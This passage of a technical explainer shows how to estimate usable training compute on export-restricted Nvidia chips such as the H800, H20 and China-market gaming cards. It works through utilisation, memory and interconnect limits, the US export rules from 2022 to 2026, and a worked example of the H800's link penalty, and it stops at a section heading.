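# Training frontier AI models on downgraded export chips and modified gaming cards

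## What training asks of a chip, and how usable compute is estimated

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and Nvidia, the American company whose graphics processors (GPUs) train most large AI models, has designed weaker versions that fall below the limits. The H800 has slower links between chips than the model it derives from, the H20 can do far less arithmetic per second, and the RTX 4090D is a gaming card with a cut-down processor. Workshops in China have also rebuilt gaming cards with twice the memory Nvidia fitted. Such hardware can train large models. The online case study *Memory* recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for its V3 model. It is unclear how much training a programme loses per chip if it can only get this hardware, compared with using the same number of flagship accelerators, the best data-centre AI chips on sale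 without export limits at the time.

The quantity to estimate is usable training compute, the arithmetic a stock of chips completes in a real training run, as opposed to what its data sheets promise. It is a product of five terms:

> usable compute = number of chips × peak throughput × utilisation × time × share of that time the cluster is running

Peak throughput is the most operations per second a chip can do in a given number format, usually measured in TFLOPS, or trillions of floating-point operations (FLOPs, in practice additions and multiplications) per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic. EleutherAI, an open research group, equates the number of GPUs × the operations each one actually achieves per second × the training time with 6 × parameters × tokens. An estimate can therefore start from either the hardware or the finished model,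 and the two results should agree.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, gives enough numbers to apply the formula. It reports an average of 558 TFLOPS per chip on Nvidia's H100, or 56% of the 989 TFLOPS listed on its data sheet. Training took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or roughly five days on 128 chips. Multiplying the average speed per chip by the GPU-hours gives a total of about 3 × 10²² operations.

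### The cost of a token

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or a piece of one. To process a token, the model does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training then runs backwards through the network, which takes two calculations of the same size for each matrix of parameters. One works out how the parameters should change, and the other how the error passes to the previous layer. These add four operations per parameter, for a total of six. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives this total in full. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, also finds that running backwards takes twice as many operations as running forwards in every layer but the first, provided the batches are large.

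For mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, the count should include only the parameters each token passes through, because these models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called "experts". DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token, according to Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Training on one token therefore takes about 0.22 trillion operations. Using the total parameter count would overstate this eighteenfold.

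The rule also leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another. Attention's share of the compute grows with the length of the text. By the textbook's estimate, for a model about 8,000 numbers wide, attention takes as much compute as the rest of the model only at around 64,000 tokens. The omission is small in ordinary pre-training, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts it at about 2% for its own run.

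Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Because the whole text is available from the start, a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model writes its own text, called rollouts. A grader scores the rollouts, and the training software uses the scored rollouts to update the parameters. Writing each token takes only the two forward operations per parameter, but the model has to produce tokens one after another, which puts quite different demands on the chip. It can also leave other chips idle because, as the Beam report notes, the throughput of a system that writes and trains at the same time depends on the supply of finished rollouts.

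### Utilisation and running time

The standard measure of utilisation is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the number of tokens processed per second, multiplied by the operations each token requires and divided by the chips' peak operations per second. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) warns against confusing MFU with the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display, which can stay high while the chip mostly waits for its memory and MFU drops.

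Reported values vary widely. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023) reports 70.5% for a 13-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's A100, a chip now two generations old. The H100 run above managed 56%, and Beam's pre-training, on the much faster B300, settled at 21%. This order is what one would expect if chips' arithmetic has sped up more than the supply of data to it, but three different models cannot prove that faster chips are harder to keep busy. Vendors' benchmarks are higher. Nvidia reports 1,233 TFLOPS per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on the closely related GB300, while Beam's 21% works out at about 470. The models differ and Nvidia tuned its own software for the test, so the gap doesn't fairly measure either team, but it does show why a benchmark is a poor substitute for a production run.

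The denominator can also mislead. Nvidia's headline figure for the H100 is about 1,979 TFLOPS, which assumes that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern; the figure for ordinary training is half that. Even the halved peak may be unattainable in practice. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* puts the H100's practical ceiling at 80 to 85% of it, and *Deep Ignorance* cites a best case of 794.5 TFLOPS, which would raise its 56% utilisation to 70%. Gaming cards come closer to their advertised peak. *LLMQ* (2025), a project for training on consumer GPUs, timed a large matrix multiplication and got about 103% of the advertised peak from an RTX 4090, but only three quarters from the L40S, a data-centre card. Comparing data sheets alone therefore overstates the H100's lead over a 4090 by roughly a quarter, before accounting for memory or links.

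The last term in the formula covers stoppages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 466 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, one every 2.8 hours, and still reports more than 90% effective training time. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, reached 97% over a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Hardware caused only some of the incidents across ByteDance's training jobs, and 17% were engineers stopping a run to change code or data.

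An analyst should avoid deducting the same loss twice. Beam's 21% falls to 18% when the average includes the slow steps after each restart, so an estimate that starts from 18% already accounts for those steps, but not for the hours when nothing ran.

### The balance point

Utilisation is where most of the difficulty lies, and it depends on four properties of a chip:

- **arithmetic**, the peak throughput
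- **memory capacity**, how much the chip can hold
- **memory bandwidth**, how fast it reads and writes its own memory
- **interconnect**, the links to other chips: NVLink or PCIe inside a server, InfiniBand or Ethernet between servers

A chip can only multiply numbers that have arrived from memory. Its balance point is its peak throughput divided by its memory bandwidth, which gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. For the H100, 989 TFLOPS divided by 3.35 terabytes per second is just under 300 operations per byte. For the older A100, the same division gives about 150, though *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (Lamy-Poirier, 2021) gives 143.

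Each calculation also has a ratio, the number of operations it performs per byte it moves. If that ratio is above the chip's balance point, arithmetic limits the speed and extra bandwidth doesn't help. If it is below, memory bandwidth limits the speed and some of the arithmetic capacity sits idle. The most common calculation in training, multiplying a batch of B tokens by a matrix of parameters with D rows and F columns, takes 2 × B × D × F operations. With 2-byte numbers and a small batch, nearly all the traffic is the matrix itself, which is 2 × D × F bytes, so the calculation performs about B operations per byte. The H100 therefore needs a batch of roughly 300 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy.

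Pre-training easily exceeds the balance point, since two million tokens per step spread over 128 GPUs gives each GPU about 16,000. Mixture-of-experts models reduce this margin somewhat, because each expert processes only the tokens routed to it. B is much smaller during generation, when each text in progress adds one token per step and B is the number of texts the chip is writing at once. The German AI company Aleph Alpha describes the same split in deployed models, where arithmetic limits the reading of a prompt and memory bandwidth limits the writing of the answer. A chip with reduced arithmetic speed but its original bandwidth has a lower balance point and may write almost as fast as before.

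The same reasoning applies to the links between chips. Dividing peak throughput by link bandwidth gives a second balance point, which is always much higher than the one for memory because links are much slower. A calculation that does fewer operations per byte sent than this is limited by communication. Chips can usually compute and communicate at the same time, so a step takes at least as long as the slower of the two and at most as long as both added together. These bounds differ by at most a factor of two, which helps outsiders estimate how long a step takes.

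### Splitting the work across chips

What travels over the links depends on how engineers divide the model. They have four main methods and usually combine several.

**Data parallelism** gives each chip a full copy of the model and its own share of the batch. After every step the chips add up their gradients, the corrections each one has computed for the parameters. With the usual ring method, each chip sends about twice the size of the gradients (*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, 2026), however many tokens it has processed, so communication takes up a smaller share of the work in bigger batches. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* shows that communication stays hidden behind computation as long as the tokens per chip exceed peak throughput divided by link bandwidth. For Google's TPU v5p, that threshold is 2,550 tokens over a single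 axis of its fast links. Halving the link speed doubles it. Beyond a certain batch size, though, extra tokens stop improving the gradient. A common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, also splits the parameters across chips and collects each layer's just before use. By Lamy-Poirier's count this raises traffic by half, but the extra traffic can overlap with the forward calculation.

**Tensor parallelism** splits each layer's matrices across chips. The chips must exchange activations, the intermediate results for each token, before and after every block of the network, and they cannot start the next calculation until the activations arrive. It is the method most sensitive to link performance. The number of chips that can share a layer efficiently is proportional to link bandwidth divided by peak throughput, so halving the bandwidth halves the number of chips. On the TPU v5p, the limit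 is 8 to 16 chips for most models. Lamy-Poirier considers the method feasible only over the fastest links, such as NVLink.

**Pipeline parallelism** gives each chip a run of consecutive layers. Each chip sends little besides its activations to the next one, which suits slow links. The drawback is idle time, because the last chip can't start until the first results reach it. With 8 stages and a batch cut into 64 pieces, this "bubble" lengthens a simple schedule by 7/64, or 11%. Better schedules remove most of it. Hagemann and colleagues found that pipelining can beat tensor parallelism even with fast links. On 128 A100s with NVLink, their 65-billion-parameter model ran best when split 2 ways by tensor parallelism and 8 ways by pipeline parallelism, and the reverse was considerably less efficient. A team with slow links therefore loses less than one might expect by avoiding tensor parallelism.

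**Expert parallelism** is used in MoE models and places different experts on different chips. Each token's activations travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back. In DeepSeek-V3, a token's vector is 14,336 bytes in a 16-bit format and goes to eight experts, so up to 115 kilobytes can leave the chip for every token at every MoE layer, with as much coming back. Unlike gradient traffic, this grows with the number of tokens, so a bigger batch does not reduce the traffic per token. According to Nvidia's Megatron Core report, these exchanges can take up to 60% of training time in a model of this kind without optimisation.

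### Memory and the 16-byte rule

The model has to be split across chips because training takes far more memory than the parameters alone. The usual estimate of 16 bytes per parameter comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on dividing this memory among chips. It assumes mixed-precision training with Adam, the most common optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates). The working copy of each parameter takes 2 bytes and its gradient another 2. Adam uses the other 12 for three 4-byte values: a more precise master copy of the parameter and two running averages of its gradients.

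By this rule, an 80 GB chip could hold the training state of a 5-billion-parameter model, with no room left for activations. Storing DeepSeek-V3's training state would take about 11 terabytes, or 137 such chips. The rule is a convention, and real runs depart from it. DeepSeek kept its gradients at 4 bytes and its running averages at 2 each, which adds up to 14 bytes per parameter by the accounting in *Memory*. The Google DeepMind textbook uses 10 bytes per parameter because it leaves out the gradients and the master copy.

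Activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, need additional memory. To save space, the chip can discard them and recompute them during the backward pass. Recomputing all of them requires a third more arithmetic per token, according to Lamy-Poirier. MFU does not count the repeated work, so utilisation falls by up to a quarter. A memory shortage therefore seldom stops a large cluster from training. It lowers utilisation instead, and adding memory can recover some of the loss.

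### Why losses are not proportional

Suppose a training step needs 10 seconds of arithmetic and 6 seconds of communication. If the two overlap perfectly, the step takes 10 seconds. Halving the link speed raises communication to 12 seconds, so the step takes 12 seconds and throughput falls by 17%. If communication had originally taken 4 seconds, it would have risen to 8 and the step would still take 10. With no overlap, the step in the first example would go from 16 seconds to 22, a 27% loss of throughput.

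Similarly, a cut to arithmetic throughput slows training less when something else already limits the chip. In Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B, a conventional model in which every token uses every parameter, but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. The rest goes to smaller operations and overheads that faster arithmetic would hardly speed up. If a chip had half the matrix throughput and were otherwise identical, a training step would take about 1.7 times as long for the Llama model and at most 1.5 times as long for DeepSeek-V3, reducing training throughput by about 41% and at most 33% respectively. This rough calculation ignores overlap between operations, but it implies that the weaker chip would run DeepSeek-V3 at a utilisation about a third higher than the flagship's. An analyst who applied the flagship's utilisation to both chips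 would therefore underrate the weaker one by about a quarter, and would overrate a chip whose only weakness is its links to other chips.

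## Identifying the chip: what each export rule cut

An estimate therefore starts by identifying which chip a programme has and which of its properties Nvidia reduced. The US government has changed its export limits several times since 2022, capping something different each time. Nvidia has mostly cut only what the limits in force at the time required, so a chip's design date is a good guide to what was cut.

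### October 2022: slower links

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its fastest data-centre chips to China. The only products affected at the time were the A100, the H100 and systems that include them, according to a company statement in a timeline by Gamers Nexus, a hardware review site. A general test followed in October. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it met two conditions at once:

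- its connections could carry 600 GB/s or more, adding up both directions and every input and output except those to memory
- its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, came to 4,800 or more

The A100 narrowly met both thresholds. Its NVLink connections carry 600 GB/s, and its 312 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic give it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, said it would apply a presumption of denial to most export license applications.

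A chip needed a licence under this test only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could leave computing speed unchanged. It reduced NVLink bandwidth to 400 GB/s and sold the resulting chips as the A800 and the H800. The 600 GB/s limit also covers a chip's PCIe connection to the rest of the server. By the figures in niyunsheng's *GPU network constants*, PCIe adds 63 GB/s each way on the H800, for a total of about 526 GB/s. BIS's condition also covered chips "programmable to have" faster links, so a limit that software could remove would not have been enough.

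In its main server version the H800 has the H100's peak throughput, memory capacity and memory bandwidth, and 44% of its NVLink speed.

### October 2023: less arithmetic

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS explained that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily). It dropped link speed from the test, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, and relied on two measures of arithmetic performance.

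One is total processing performance (TPP), a tidier version of the 2022 score. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

> TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

Data sheets already count a multiply-accumulate (one multiplication plus one addition) as two operations, so an analyst can calculate the score by multiplying the TFLOPS on the data sheet by the number of bits. If a chip handles several formats, the highest result counts. BIS uses dense figures, which leave out the speedup from skipping zeros, known as sparsity. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so most formats give the same score. For the H100, 989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 differ only by rounding.

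The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. Without it, Baker McKenzie explains, buyers could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same combined power. The controls cover a data-centre chip if it has any of these:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more
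- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more

Gaming cards face fewer restrictions. If Nvidia neither designs nor markets a chip for data centres, only the 4,800 limit applies, whatever the chip's density.

The calculation for the three chips that matter most here is short:

- **H100:** 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 limit. The H800 has the same score, which is why the new rule ended its sales.
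- **H20:** 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under 2,400.
- **RTX 4090D:** about 588 × 8 = 4,700, just under the 4,800 that applies to gaming cards.

Nvidia had the H20 ready within weeks, along with two smaller data-centre chips, the L20 and the L2. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described them as exactly at the limit on both measures. A different limit constrains each chip. The H20 uses the H100's 814 mm² die, which gives it a density of 2.9, so its TPP has to stay below 2,400. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,910, so its density has to stay below 3.2, and it is 3.1. The L2 exceeds that density, so its TPP has to stay below 1,600. A chip with a much higher TPP than the H20 would have needed a density below 1.6 to avoid the controls. At a TPP of 4,800, that means 3,000 mm² of silicon, or nearly four H100 dies.

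The H20 has 85% less arithmetic throughput than the H100, and disabled cores account for only part of the cut. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China-Specific Cut-Down GPUs* puts the loss of cores at 41%, which alone would leave about 1,170 TFLOPS in FP8. The H20 delivers 296, so its remaining cores must also do matrix arithmetic at about a quarter of their normal rate. Scaling the H100's throughput by core count would give a figure for the H20 about four times too high.

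BIS no longer limited interconnect bandwidth and had never limited memory, so Nvidia had no reason to cut either. The H20 has the same 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth as the H100, and its memory is larger and faster.

The RTX 4090D lost much less. An ordinary RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, which is 10% over the limit, and Nvidia brought the 4090D under it by disabling 11% of the cores.

### April 2025: memory bandwidth

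The H20 remained on open sale for more than a year. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. Instead of the $5.5 billion in that headline, Nvidia booked a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold H20s and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s (NVIDIA, 2025).

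BIS appears to have done this by letter. Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* explains that an "is informed" letter privately notifies a company of a risk, and that this alone creates a licence requirement for the recipient. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, announced a similar requirement that week. BIS published no thresholds. The best available figures come from Intel, which told Chinese customers that spring, according to the Financial Times, that it would need a licence for chips with any of the following:

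- 1,400 GB/s or more of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s or more of input and output
- 1,700 GB/s or more for the two combined

The H20, with 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 900 GB/s of NVLink, is far over the first and the last.

Nvidia's next gaming card suggests that these numbers are right. The RTX 5090D went on sale in China in January 2025 with the processor and memory of the RTX 5090 but slower AI arithmetic. Nvidia advertises 2,375 trillion FP4 operations per second with the sparsity bonus, or about 1,188 without it, which gives a TPP of 4,750. That was low enough for the 2023 rule, but the card's memory runs at 1,792 GB/s. Khan's *GeForce RTX 5090D Is Reportedly Getting Banned In China In Q2* relayed reports that Nvidia had asked its card makers to pause preparations and that sales would end that spring. In August Nvidia released the RTX 5090D V2, with the same arithmetic speed,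 24 GB of memory instead of 32, and 1,344 GB/s of bandwidth, just below 1,400. An analyst who sees "5090D" in an inventory should check which version it is.

Washington had signalled in July that it might allow H20 sales again as part of a trade truce with China, Fortune (2025) reported. By December BIS had licensed only limited quantities, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Chinese regulators had meanwhile banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another downgraded chip, apparently to favour domestic makers.

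### January 2026: the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the rules, opening a licensing route to China for a chip that Nvidia had never weakened. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications for China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It still presumes denial for chips that reach either limit.

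The H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, is well under both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. BIS seems to have set the limits around the other chip it names, AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still exceed the TPP limit. The B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, and even the B30A, a proposed export version with roughly half the B300's performance, would have about 27,000.

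Under the rule, a laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment, and the exporter must certify that the chips are not for military users and that American customers will not have to wait longer for theirs. Total exports of a chip model to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped of that model to American customers. Read literally, this bars chips made only for China, because none have been shipped to American customers. The rule therefore gives Nvidia no reason to design another China-only chip like the H20.

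### What Nvidia can sell to China now

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the United States for testing. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from Hopper, the generation that includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that these shipments had stopped, but did not explain why or say whether they would resume. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reports that the company also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast.

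The halt is a commercial fact and the law has not changed with it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rule that took effect on 19 November, lists no change to the January policy among its main points. That rule mostly concerns data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and it includes a limit on compute per data centre. As of early December 2026, the position on direct sales is as follows:

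- **No licence needed:** data-centre chips below the 2023 limits and gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800, as long as they also stay under the unpublished bandwidth limits. The RTX 5090D V2 qualifies.
- **Licence possible:** the H200 and other chips on general sale in the United States below the January 2026 limits. The H20 also needs a licence.
- **Licence very unlikely:** the B300 and other chips above those limits.

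A separate rule restricts exports for use in supercomputers above a certain size, whatever chips they contain. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that Tencent's H20 installation and the H800 cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 probably both violated it.

The Chinese government is the other obstacle. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because it had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne, though several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An analyst should not yet count the chips in Hong Kong as usable compute.

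### The specifications side by side

The peak figures below are dense TFLOPS, and the link speeds add up both directions. The B300 represents the current flagships.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 989 | 1,979 | none | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| H800 SXM | 989 | 1,979 | none | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | NVLink, 400 GB/s | 700 W |
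| H20 | 148 | 296 | none | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | 400 W |
| H200 SXM | 989 | 1,979 | none | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| RTX 4090D | 147 | 588 | none | about 4,700 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s | PCIe, 64 GB/s | 425 W |
| RTX 5090D | 148–210 | 594 | 1,188 | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | PCIe, 128 GB/s | 575 W |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 54,000 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | NVLink, 1,800 GB/s | 1,100 W |

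The rows for the H100 and H200 agree with SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* and *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. The B300's FP8, FP4 and bandwidth figures are IFP's figures for an eight-chip server divided by eight. IFP lists peaks about 11% higher for the GB300, which pairs the same generation of chip with Nvidia's own processor. The H800 row and the gaming cards' memory, links and power follow Nvidia's specifications.

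The arithmetic speeds of the two gaming cards are less certain, because they are scaled down from those of the RTX 4090 and 5090. Nvidia advertises only one arithmetic speed for the 5090D, so its BF16 speed is unclear. It is 148 TFLOPS if Nvidia slowed all formats equally, and 210 TFLOPS if Nvidia left BF16 alone, which would have been legal.

The FP8 column also overstates how fast both gaming cards would be in training. To multiply matrices, a chip adds up long series of products, and training software normally keeps these running totals in 32 bits. Nvidia's data-centre chips do this at their full rated speed, but its gaming cards slow down by half. The gaming cards' BF16 figures already include this slowdown, but their FP8 figures do not. Including it would cut the 4090D's FP8 figure from 588 to 294. TPP takes into account the length of the numbers being multiplied but not the length of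 the running totals, so it is calculated from the faster mode. This is why the RTX 4090D has twice the H20's TPP but almost exactly the same peak in BF16.

TPP exaggerates Blackwell's lead because Blackwell's score depends on FP4. The B300's TPP is 3.4 times the H100's, but its BF16 and FP8 throughput is only 2.3 times as high. IFP therefore warns against using TPP to compare chip generations.

The table also leaves out how many chips NVLink connects, which is eight in Hopper servers and 72 in GB300 systems. The power column covers only the chip. SemiAnalysis puts an H200 at 1.37 kW including its share of the surrounding equipment, about twice the chip's own 700 W.

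### Common errors in specifications

Published figures for these chips are often wrong or mislabelled, and some of the mistakes are large enough to ruin an estimate.

The most common mistake is to quote a sparse figure as a dense one. This is easy to do with the H100, because 1,979 TFLOPS is both its sparse peak in BF16 and its dense peak in FP8. A comparison table from the University of Tübingen marks the sparse values with an asterisk, but people often drop such marks when they copy the figures. The opposite mistake is to halve a figure that is already dense. TPP is a quick way to check the figure for a downgraded export chip, because Nvidia designs these chips to come in just under a limit. If the H20's 296 TFLOPS were a sparse figure, its TPP would be only 1,184, and Nvidia would have given up half of the performance it was allowed to sell.

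A throughput figure without its number format can be just as misleading. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists the H20 at 296 TFLOPS without mentioning that this is FP8. Compared with the H100's 989 TFLOPS in BF16, that figure makes the H20 appear to have 30% of the H100's throughput, twice the true share.

Many of these chips also come in two forms. The SXM version is a module that plugs into a special server board, and the PCIe version is a card for ordinary servers, with a lower power limit. The H100 PCIe has 756 TFLOPS in BF16 and 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, according to the Tübingen table, and the H800 PCIe matches it. Using these values for the H800 SXM understates its arithmetic throughput by 24% and its memory bandwidth by 40%, and may lead readers to conclude that the export rules reduced the chip's performance far more than they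 did.

Link speeds are easy to misread because some sources count one direction and others count both. SemiAnalysis gives the H100's NVLink speed as 450 GB/s, which is 900 GB/s under the two-way count used by Nvidia and the export rules. The H800's 400 GB/s is a two-way figure, so comparing it with 450 makes the cut look like 11% when it was 56%.

The H20 probably has fast NVLink connections. Nvidia designed it after BIS had stopped restricting chips by link speed, and the US government cited interconnect bandwidth as one reason for restricting it in 2025. Some websites claim that its links are slow or that it has no NVLink at all, perhaps by analogy with the H800.

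News reports sometimes misread the rules. In 2024 Tom's Hardware reported that a new limit of 70 TFLOPS would end sales of the RTX 4090D, then corrected the story under the headline *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'*. Copies of the original claim may still turn up in searches. The control on AI chips has never had a 70-TFLOPS limit, and whether it covers the 4090D depends on the card's TPP.

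## Estimating the cost of slower links: the H800

The H800 is the easiest downgraded export chip to assess because only one of its weaknesses, the slower NVLink, matters for training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) mentions only one other change from the H100, slower 64-bit arithmetic, and language models train in much shorter number formats. If an H800 is slower than an H100 on the same job, the cause is almost certainly the links.

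An H800 can send 200 GB/s in one direction. An H100 can send 450 GB/s, the figure *MoE Parallel Folding* (2025) gives for Nvidia's own H100 cluster. At peak BF16 speed, the balance point for links, where computing and sending data take equal time, is about 4,900 operations per byte sent on an H800 and 2,200 on an H100.

The older A800 needs only about 1,600 operations per byte sent, because it has the same links as the H800 and a third of the arithmetic speed. It has more link bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than an H100. *Hiding Communication Cost in Distributed LLM Training via Micro-batch Co-execution* (2024) reports utilisation of 52 to 64% on A800s, but H800s won't necessarily match that, even though both chips have 400 GB/s links.

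### One layer, worked through

Tensor parallelism depends most on fast links, so it gives the worst case. Suppose a team splits one layer of a dense model, in which every token uses every parameter, across the eight chips of one server and trains it on 4,096 tokens. The layer is 8,192 numbers wide and has 0.86 billion parameters, like a layer in Meta's Llama 2 70B.

The arithmetic comes to 6 × 0.86 billion × 4,096, or about 21 trillion operations. Each chip does an eighth of that, 2.6 trillion. At the full 989 TFLOPS this would take 2.7 ms, but real matrix multiplications are slower. At 60% of peak, the arithmetic takes 4.43 ms on either chip.

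The chips must communicate because each holds only a slice of each matrix and so produces only part of each result. The eight chips add their parts together and give every chip the total, an operation called an all-reduce. A layer has two blocks, attention and the feed-forward network, and each block needs one all-reduce on the forward pass and one on the backward pass, so each layer needs four.

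Each exchange covers one 2-byte number for every token and every position across the layer's width:

> 4,096 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 67 MB

With the ring method on eight chips, each chip sends 2 × 7/8 of this, or 117 MB. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same formula for the traffic "per layer", but the formula covers only one exchange. Four exchanges come to 470 MB per chip, which takes 2.35 ms at 200 GB/s and 1.04 ms at 450 GB/s.

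If arithmetic and communication don't overlap, the layer takes 4.43 + 2.35 = 6.78 ms on H800s and 4.43 + 1.04 = 5.47 ms on H100s. The H800 therefore needs 24% more time, which means 19% lower throughput. The throughput figure is the one to use when converting chips into compute. The number of tokens doesn't change these percentages, since doubling it doubles both the arithmetic and the traffic.

Two measurements suggest the method is sound. Shen, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *FlexLink*, timed all-reduces on a server with eight H800s and measured 107 GB/s with Nvidia's standard communication library. At that rate, the layer's four exchanges of 67 MB take 2.5 ms, 7% more than the calculated time. They used larger messages, which usually travel more efficiently, so the layer's exchanges may actually take slightly longer.

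The other check comes from *FLUX*, a 2024 paper by Chang, Bao and colleagues at ByteDance. They trained Llama 2 70B and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 128 A100s with eight-way tensor parallelism, and found that communication took 8 to 11% of the time. The layer calculation for an A100 gives 10% for the Llama model and 7% for GPT-3.

### How the answer changes with the assumptions

The 19% loss depends on several assumptions. DeepSeek's engineers got only about 160 of the H800's 200 GB/s in practice, and the H100 may fall equally short of its rating. The arithmetic may run at 40% of peak instead of 60%, which would make communication a smaller share of the total time. The team may also split the layer across four chips or train a model with wider layers. Doubling a layer's width doubles its traffic but quadruples its arithmetic.

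| Assumption | H800 | H100 | Extra time on H800 | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example as above | 6.78 ms | 5.47 ms | 24% | 19% |
| Links at 80% of rated speed | 7.37 ms | 5.73 ms | 28% | 22% |
| Arithmetic at 40% of peak | 8.99 ms | 7.69 ms | 17% | 15% |
| Split across 4 chips | 10.87 ms | 9.75 ms | 11% | 10% |
| Layer 12,288 wide, as in GPT-3 | 12.90 ms | 10.95 ms | 18% | 15% |
| Software hides 72% of communication | 5.09 ms | 4.72 ms | 8% | 7% |
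| Software hides all communication | 4.43 ms | 4.43 ms | 0% | 0% |

Overlapping communication with arithmetic makes the biggest difference, but standard training software does little of this in tensor parallelism. *HOCCL* (Fei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) profiled training on 32 H800s and found that tensor-parallel traffic hardly overlapped with arithmetic.

ByteDance's Flux software gets around this by cutting each multiplication into small tiles and sending each tile's result as soon as it is ready, while the chip is still working on the others. On eight H800s, this hid an average of 72% of the communication time, ranging from 37% to 93% depending on the size and type of operation. The table's 72% row assumes the same share is hidden on the H100.

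The gain was smaller in complete training steps. On 128 H800s, Flux ran at most 10% faster than Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training software, which didn't overlap this traffic. A 10% speedup cuts running time by 9%. If that 9% was 72% of the communication time, then communication had taken about 13% of the running time, well below the 35% in the example layer. The H100's links would have cut communication time by five ninths, saving about 7% of the running time. Using the two ends of Flux's range instead of the 72% average gives savings of 5 to 14%.

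This inference is cruder than the layer calculation, but it includes the other parts of a real run, such as pipeline idle time and slow arithmetic. A figure of 19% therefore probably overestimates the loss for most whole runs, even without special software.

### How DeepSeek-V3 avoided most of the loss

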